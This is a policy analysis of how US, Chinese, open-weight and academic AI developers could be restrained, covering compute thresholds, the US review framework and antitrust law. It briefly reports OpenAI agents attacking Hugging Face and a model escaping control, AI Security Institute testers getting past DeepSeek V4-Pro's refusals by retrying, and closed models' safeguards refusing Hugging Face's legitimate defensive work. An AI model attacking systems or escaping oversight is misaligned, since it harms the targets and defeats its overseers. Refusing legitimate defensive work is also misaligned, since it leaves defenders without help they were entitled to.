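Some Chinese developers are already parties to a restraint agreement. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. On paper, this promise commits them to more than the White House Accord would, because it can rule out building a model altogether. But the sixteen companies also promised to publish their risk thresholds by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline. Without published thresholds, an outsider cannot tell when the promise would require the company to stop.

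Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and support safety research. These promises are close to the accord's terms for American companies' internal teams. Like the accord, the commitments are voluntary and do not limit the speed of AI development.

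China also has binding AI rules, which the United States mostly lacks at the national level. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

These rules control what reaches the public, and the assessments focus heavily on banned political content. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a model well beyond the frontier without breaking them. The rules give Beijing a practical way to delay a public service, whereas the American review of new models before release is voluntary. China could therefore enforce a delay in release more easily than a limit on training, which would need new rules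 and a way to inspect computing centres.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI accidents. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

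In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

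Without a clear definition of a reportable incident, it is not obvious whether Washington would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face at once, or only if the agents reached Chinese computers. Each government also has a reason to stay silent, since reporting that a model escaped control would reveal an embarrassing failure and some of what the model can do.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was only an expectation, whereas they had already agreed on the alert channel. Common testing methods could be useful later, because two countries cannot agree to stop at a level of capability if they measure it differently.

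Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent also described an understanding about military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement.

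Trump said the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or how they would apply. The guardrails could prove important, but he had just told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

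By early December, the firm result was the promise of an alert channel. None of the published accounts of these meetings mentions a limit on training, computing power or speed. The next chance to add one is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Speaking about US-China relations in general rather than AI, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" and was open to a deal "of some kind", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

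### Could a third country take the lead?

Suppose that the two governments did agree to slow down. Every other country would then be an outsider. After the Shenzhen meeting Trump suggested that none of them was close to the United States and China, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That seems right for now, but several have serious programmes:

- France has Mistral AI, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. That is less than half of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on computing for research in 2024 alone.
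- The United Arab Emirates announced plans with the United States in May 2025 for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It has the money and the electricity for frontier training, but its plans rely on American chips.
- South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, with the aim of reaching at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. Nvidia announced two months later that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips.

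A country that aims for 95 per cent of frontier capability does not plan to lead, but it would end up very near the frontier if the frontier stopped moving.

The simple version of Gan's equation gives a rough idea of how long a third country might take to catch up with a halted leader. Suppose the country starts twice as far behind the leader as Gan's follower does, its own research is a quarter as fast, and it can copy the leader as easily as the follower can. It would catch up in about 34 months, compared with 16 for the follower. If it started with a downloaded Chinese model, and so was no further behind than China, it would need about 28 months. These starting points are hypothetical. Chips and researchers that the two powers no longer used could also move to the third country and shorten the wait.

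On these assumptions, a one-year halt by two countries would not need anyone else to sign, but a three-year halt would. If the two countries slowed down instead of stopping, they could stay ahead of third countries for longer.

The two powers also have some control over how fast the others advance, because nearly everyone depends on them for chips. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would severely disrupt the Emirati plans if he enforced it. His administration had also begun to scrutinise exports of processors to several countries more closely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But such controls, like the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, can push a country to develop its own technology or buy from China.

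Some foreign laboratories may be easier to persuade because they have already accepted in principle that some models are too dangerous to build. Mistral, the Emirati company G42 and South Korea's Naver and Samsung all did so by making the Seoul promise. The two powers could ask them to adopt common thresholds, though a government that had no part in writing the agreement might object to it for the same reasons as Beijing.

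### "If we slow down, China wins"

This claim is the most common objection to American restraint, and it combines three premises:

1. China would carry on while the United States slowed down.
2. China would then overtake it.
3. The country in front would gain a decisive advantage.

Bessent gave the administration's view on 20 November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

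China would probably carry on if the United States slowed down alone. Nothing that Chinese officials or developers have said suggests otherwise. But this prediction does not apply to a joint slowdown, and the administration itself accepts that rivals can make agreements. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. A limit on pace would require both countries to give up far more, so the military understanding does not show that such a limit is possible, but rivalry alone does not rule it out.

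Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Qian disputes China's advantages in engineers, electricity and data, which people who expect it to overtake often cite. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace advanced chips. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

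Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the administration has less to fear from a short slowdown than its own slogan implies. A longer one would be riskier, because China is building its own chip industry and its chip shortage may not last.

The idea of a decisive advantage rests mostly on assertion. After Shenzhen, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", but did not explain how. The cyberattacks that worry Bessent do not depend on China winning, because hackers can carry them out with models behind the American frontier, and could do so even if the United States never slowed down.

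The attacks come from American as well as Chinese models, although Bessent claimed in the interview Frudd quotes that they come only from Chinese ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked as many as 100 organisations with AI agents, using DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude.

The Hugging Face attack also raises doubts about whether stronger American models are the best defence. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried defending itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in telling this story. Stronger models may still be useful for defence, since the American companies could have given his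 team special access. But they could also give such access to their existing models while slowing down work on the next ones.

The best reply to the slogan is to accept that China would carry on and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but to point out that a slowdown shorter than the time China needs to catch up would not lose the lead. The administration could answer that nobody knows exactly how long that would take and that a mistake might be irreversible. These are good reasons to stop well short of the estimate and to keep watching Chinese progress, but they do not justify never slowing down. Qian warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

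## Open-weight developers and academic consortia

A short slowdown might keep the United States ahead of China but still fail to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, because a developer in second place can give everybody those capabilities by publishing its model.

Open-weight developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States, let anyone download their models' weights. Academic consortia, which bring together universities, public laboratories and volunteers, usually publish their training data and methods too. Neither group can recall what it has released. If Moonshot signed a restraint agreement, the agreement would cover its future models, but people would still have the copies of Kimi K3 they had downloaded.

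A company that keeps its weights private can correct a mistake more easily. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company could switch off two models for everybody. Meta had no such option when its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023. It had offered the model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

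### One release, step by step

The Swiss language model Apertus is an example of where an agreement could act. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and published it in September 2025. Apertus is not dangerous, but a dangerous model could be built and published the same way.

The team trained Apertus on up to 4,096 chips of Alps, a public supercomputer. An agreement has the most power at the training stage, because the computing centre could refuse the machine time, inspectors could check what the chips were doing, and stopping the run early would leave no finished model to recall. But this works only if the agreement binds whoever controls the chips, so one signed by Switzerland but not China would not restrict a cluster in Shanghai.

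After training, a developer can still test its model, hold it back or offer it only as a service on its own computers. While it runs the service, it can watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards. It loses all these options once it puts the weights online, so the release decision is the last chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

The Apertus team uploaded its model's weights to Hugging Face, and the telecoms company Swisscom offered the model to business customers. The parties to an agreement could ask such hosts to delete a model or stop running it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump administration considered a rule of this kind in 2025, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Such a rule would discourage law-abiding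 companies from hosting models, but it would not reach copies on private disks or on servers in other countries.

An agreement can also act on large-scale use. Serving a million customers, or running thousands of copies of a model to do AI research, takes a data centre, and its owner can ask customers what they are doing. A hacker needs much less computing power. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

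So after a release, an agreement might still stop an outsider from using the model to automate AI research on ten thousand chips, but could not stop a hacker from using it to attack a hospital. Safeguards inside the model are little help, because anyone with the weights can train them away. AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's refusals without any training, by retrying the task a few times.

### How far open models trail the frontier

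The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and about 7 points, so open models were not catching up on this measure.

Individual scores show how rough such figures are. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. By these dates K2.6 was five to eight months behind, which is more than the average. But its confidence interval runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the whole gap. Open models may also do better on public tests than on private ones, in which case the index would understate the lag.

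AISI measured only skill in cyberattacks, and its estimate of four to seven months comes from two tests:

- The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.
- The second used simulated networks. An attack on the main one takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

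AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the comparison doesn't measure how either model would do against a well-protected company. Its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may slightly exaggerate the lag. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But it warned that these results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

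Later tests suggest that open models did not keep up with that jump. The Decoder reported that in the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but was well behind the leading American models. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. As of December 2026, it therefore seems reasonable to plan for a lag of about six months in cyber skills and four in general capability.

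A model that far behind can still do damage. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches its users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### When a pause outlasts the lag

Suppose the companies with the best closed models halt development on 1 January, while open-weight developers, four months behind, continue. If the open-weight developers keep the same pace, by 1 May anyone will be able to download a model as good as the best one in January.

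By May, the pause would have eliminated the defenders' lead. It would not by itself have given attackers better tools, because the same capability would have become public at about the same time without it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Normally, a hospital facing May's open models could protect itself with closed ones that are four months ahead. Four months into a pause, it would have nothing better than the attackers have. A six-month halt would still give safety researchers six more months, but defenders would have no advantage for the last two.

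If the pause went on, an open-weight developer might end up with the most capable model. This would worry a government less than a secret Chinese lead, because its own companies could download the model. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the winner's advantage would be small. But the danger that led the parties to pause would keep growing, and anyone could remove the safeguards from the models.

The parties also cannot be sure that an open-weight developer will keep releasing its weights once it takes the lead. Meta and Alibaba both became known in AI for their open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an online service.

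Controls on hosting and large-scale use would also become somewhat less effective during a long pause. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. If this trend continued through a two-year pause, people could run models at home that are as capable as the best ones built before the pause.

### The American review of August 2026

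This suggests that a check before release matters most for open-weight models. The United States did the opposite in August 2026, when it completed the voluntary review framework that Trump's June executive order had called for. Officials explained the framework to companies on 4 August but had still not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders know about it mostly from people whom officials had briefed.

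People who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The government has 30 days to review such a model before release. During that time, the company must limit its employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

The exemption for open models covers Chinese models as well as American ones. The definition that Axios obtained leaves out every open model, wherever its developer is. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, both describe an exemption for American companies' open models, but Ramkumar also writes that only makers of closed American models would submit them for review. Fortune (2026)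 counts the open releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot among the models that escape oversight.

Both American and Chinese open models are therefore exempt, but the exemption matters in practice only to American developers. The review depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios, and "China doesn't care about that."

The available reports give no official reason for the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese models. Both explanations fit the administration's wish to avoid slowing the industry, but they are outsiders' guesses.

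The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so one checkpoint cannot suit both. A government can download an open model and test it without the developer's permission, but by then everyone else can download it too, and the government can only warn people about what it finds.

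The exemption also creates an awkward incentive for companies to avoid a 30-day wait by publishing their weights, which they can never reverse. The incentive is weak because the review is voluntary, but it would grow if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the exemption. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

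### The July letter

On 24 July, eleven days before the August meeting, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked the government to leave open models alone. By August, more than 250 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX, Mistral and Hugging Face. If SpaceX's signature counts for xAI, Anthropic is the only one of the six companies in the White House Accord that did not sign.

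Anthropic may not have refused to sign the letter, but it had plenty of reasons to dislike it. The company does not publish the weights of its Claude models, and it wants the government to disrupt distillation. The signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the White House was accusing China of large-scale theft from American AI companies at about the same time.

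The signatories argue that open models reduce prices and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep its patients' data there. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. They admit that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

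Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model against OpenAI's agents gives some support to the argument about defence. AISI also says that some of its safety research requires access to model weights.

The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When somebody finds a flaw in a program, users can protect themselves by installing the repaired version, but attackers who have a model that can plan a devastating attack have no reason to replace it with a safer one. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule for a release that nobody can undo.

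Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that become more attractive when models are free. Anthropic competes with those free models, so critics can argue that safety rules protect established companies like it.

The two sides are closer on pacing than they seem, because the letter does not discuss limits on training. Such limits would affect open and closed developers equally, whereas strict tests before release would be harder on open developers, who cannot correct a model once it is released. A company could sign the letter and still accept a joint limit on the size of training runs.

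The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which leading American laboratories would regularly publish capable open-weight models, each after an independent risk evaluation, and would receive protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. This would add a check before publication, which the August framework lacks. It would also lead to more releases that nobody can recall, so the plan's safety would depend on evaluators being willing to reject a model.

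### Academic consortia

The best-known consortium is BigScience, in which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers from dozens of countries built the language model BLOOM. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government provided a public supercomputer. The group published BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models along with their training data, code and copies saved at different points in training, so that other researchers can study how a model learns. In Europe, about 20 universities, companies and computing centres began the OpenEuroLLM project in February 2025 to build open models for European languages. Its three-year budget of €37.4 million is probably less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024.

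It isn't obvious who could sign a restraint agreement on behalf of a consortium like the one behind BLOOM, which had about a thousand volunteers. But consortia depend on public money and computers, so a government can restrain them more easily than it can a company with its own chips. France, for example, could have stopped BLOOM by denying the project time on the public supercomputer used to train it.

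### What a limit on computing would catch

Several proposals identify dangerous training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. For a language model of the usual design, the number is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the model. Training therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations.

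The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of that threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22.

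The table compares five models with these limits. Epoch AI estimated the figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, and calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. The other figures are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple of the MIRI ceiling | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
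| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 | 6.6 |

Apertus and Kimi K2.5 were trained with similar amounts of computing, but only Kimi K2.5 was near the frontier. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, two points below GPT-5, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated computing. The EU threshold therefore excludes a model close to the frontier of six months earlier. The MIRI ceiling would cover Kimi K2.5, but it would also bar the Swiss from training another Apertus. No single computing threshold could separate the two models by danger, because they differ in their data and methods.

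### European exemptions

A model that crosses the EU threshold remains legal, but its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model twice the size of Apertus, trained on the same amount of text, would cross the threshold. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market.

The Act exempts developers of models below the threshold from preparing technical documentation for regulators and business customers if they publish the model under a free and open-source licence. They must still follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A licence that permits only non-commercial use does not qualify.

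This leniency ends once a model poses a systemic risk. An open-weight developer then has the same duties as a closed one, though it has fewer ways to reduce risks after release. The Act's strictest rules therefore apply to the most powerful open models, which the American review leaves out.

The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for research, or for research and testing before they go on the market. A university could train a very large model for an experiment and keep it in the laboratory without falling under the Act, but it would lose the exemption if it offered the model to the public. A developer that plans to market a model must notify the European Commission as soon as it knows that the training will cross the threshold.

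### Restricting research

Consortia influence the frontier more through their methods than their models. An outsider that could download Kimi K3 would gain little from Apertus, but it might learn a great deal from a published account of how to train a model cheaply. Nonprofits also adopt methods from companies. In 2024 DeepSeek described a reinforcement learning technique called GRPO, which Ai2 later used to train OLMo models.

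A limit on computing gradually weakens as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a training run at the MIRI ceiling would produce a model that takes 8 × 10^24 operations today, more than Apertus or Kimi K2.5 used. The parties could lower the ceiling every year, but they would need to inspect smaller and smaller groups of chips.

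The MIRI draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research that makes verification harder might include work on training large models on small groups of chips scattered over many buildings. Inspectors would look for breaches through methods such as interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers.

The obvious objection to banning research is academic freedom. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and American courts rarely let the government ban a publication in advance. Deciding what to ban is also difficult in practice. A more efficient training method could help a rogue laboratory build a superintelligence, but it could also help a hospital train a small model to read X-rays. Safety researchers often need the same methods and might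 avoid useful work if they could not tell whether it was legal.

The paper defends its restrictions as narrow, and scientists already accept limits on experiments with dangerous pathogens. The computing rules would also leave room for ordinary university work, because the draft allows up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A university could run many experiments on such a cluster without asking permission. A ban on certain ideas would be much more intrusive, because it could apply to someone with a single chip or none.

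An agreement to withhold AI research would be hard to enforce against outsiders. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments that might lead to an atomic bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. American physicists did hold back their papers from 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

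## Smaller companies and the competition-law objection

A small AI company, unlike a university consortium, competes for customers and staff with the parties to a restraint agreement. It may win some customers and staff while those parties hold back, but they may write safety rules that it cannot afford to follow. Many critics of pacing regard a slowdown among the leading companies as a cartel, which American law forbids.

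### What a smaller company can gain

A slowdown doesn't make existing models worse, so customers have little reason to leave when it begins. They leave when someone else offers a better model, or an equally good one for less. If the leaders limit training but sell everything they have built, an outsider must match their best models to attract these customers. If the leaders delay releases instead, the outsider only has to match the older models still on sale.

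Even a slight shift in revenue could transform a small company. Suppose that the leaders together earn $100 billion a year and lose 1 per cent of that to an outsider with revenue of $480 million. The outsider's revenue would triple, and it could use the growth to raise money for chips.

Staff can move too, because California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The parties also can't lawfully agree not to hire one another's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over such agreements, and all six settled. AI researchers have often left to start rivals. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. But none of them left because OpenAI had slowed down, and there is no good public evidence yet that the pacing pledges of September 2026 led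 customers or staff to switch companies.

### The cartel objection

Some smaller companies expect to lose more than they gain. Aidan Gomez is a co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian developer that made the Seoul promise in 2024. He objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The full objection has four premises:

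1. The signatories are competitors.
2. They agree to limit their output or innovation.
3. Their customers lose as a result.
4. Outsiders cannot afford the standards that the signatories set, so the signatories keep their position.

The signatories compete, but competitors may lawfully cooperate on many things. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. AI safety is harder to separate from competition. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter AI Central, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival can release its model.

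On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers nationwide, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to limit AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, since praising an essay is not a promise to slow down, and Musk had said that research was unlikely to slow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement and not just similar behaviour. The companies would find it much harder to deny an agreement if they took Amodei's second step and set joint limits on development.

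The subscribers say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they may struggle to prove it. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers argued that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. Subscribers also gain if a slowdown prevents a disaster, and for most of them that would be worth more than an earlier upgrade. It is less clear that a court may consider this benefit.

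The affordability premise depends on who has to follow the standards. The White House Accord costs Cohere nothing while it remains voluntary. AI Central argues that the signatories already operate most of the accord's controls and could easily obey a law modelled on it, while smaller developers would have to build everything from scratch. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.02 per cent from one earning $50 billion. Legislators can avoid this problem by exempting small companies, but those companies could then compete for the leaders' customers without following the standards.

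Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at Georgetown University on 15 September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes him as adding, "That sure sounds like moat digging." He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, though Amodei had just asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations.

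Ferguson objected to the combination, and not every company was asking for both. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on the same day that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Three weeks later, however, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". A slowdown could reduce the danger even if the companies' motives are selfish, but selfish motives are a good reason not to let them write the terms alone.

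### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bars companies from restraining trade through a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy". It applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down by itself does not breach it. Huamani reports that the subscribers accept this and object only to collective restraint.

This leaves some room for companies to pace development without a contract, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. Matching a rival's speed is not a conspiracy if each company decides independently. But meetings and public promises about speed could persuade a court that they had agreed.

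Once a court finds an agreement, it has two ways to judge it:

- Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that the court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. They include price fixing, dividing up markets and bare limits on output.
- The court judges most others by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show harm to competition, and the companies can then show a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

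The law firm Holland & Knight says in an October 2026 analysis that this choice would decide whether a pacing agreement survives a competition-law challenge. A collective promise to slow capabilities could look like a bare limit on output, and a safety motive would probably not excuse it. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different.

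Courts may give safety little weight even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. The companies could argue instead that common safety tests help competition because customers buy more AI when they can trust it, though this argument supports shared tests better than it supports a limit on the pace of AI development.

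The penalties include up to ten years in prison for individuals, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a company that slowed down could not sue a rival that broke its promise to do the same.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Under the Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research and production ventures by the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days is also liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's confidential information. The Act could therefore protect a joint alignment laboratory run by Anthropic and Google, but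 not an agreement to cap each other's training runs.

### What government involvement changes

Informal approval from officials does not give companies immunity from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that government officials had known about it. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would have given them no immunity. Praise from Trump for a pacing agreement would not protect the companies either.

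Formal guidance gives more protection. The Justice Department can publish a general policy, or tell a company in a "business review letter" whether it would challenge a particular plan. These statements bind only the agency that makes them. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that states and private plaintiffs can still sue, though a court may find the guidance persuasive.

An exemption has to come from Congress, and Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might already provide one. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.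 A president who considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national defence could try to use Section 708 for an agreement to pace AI development, but Trump has rejected a slowdown.

Congress could also impose a speed limit by law, so companies would not need an agreement with each other.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the government has granted an exemption or issued antitrust guidance on pacing. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported in September that the Justice Department was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, offered to meet the laboratories but said that none had asked. On 3 December, the department published a memo on AI, which Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes as a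 reminder of companies' existing legal obligations.

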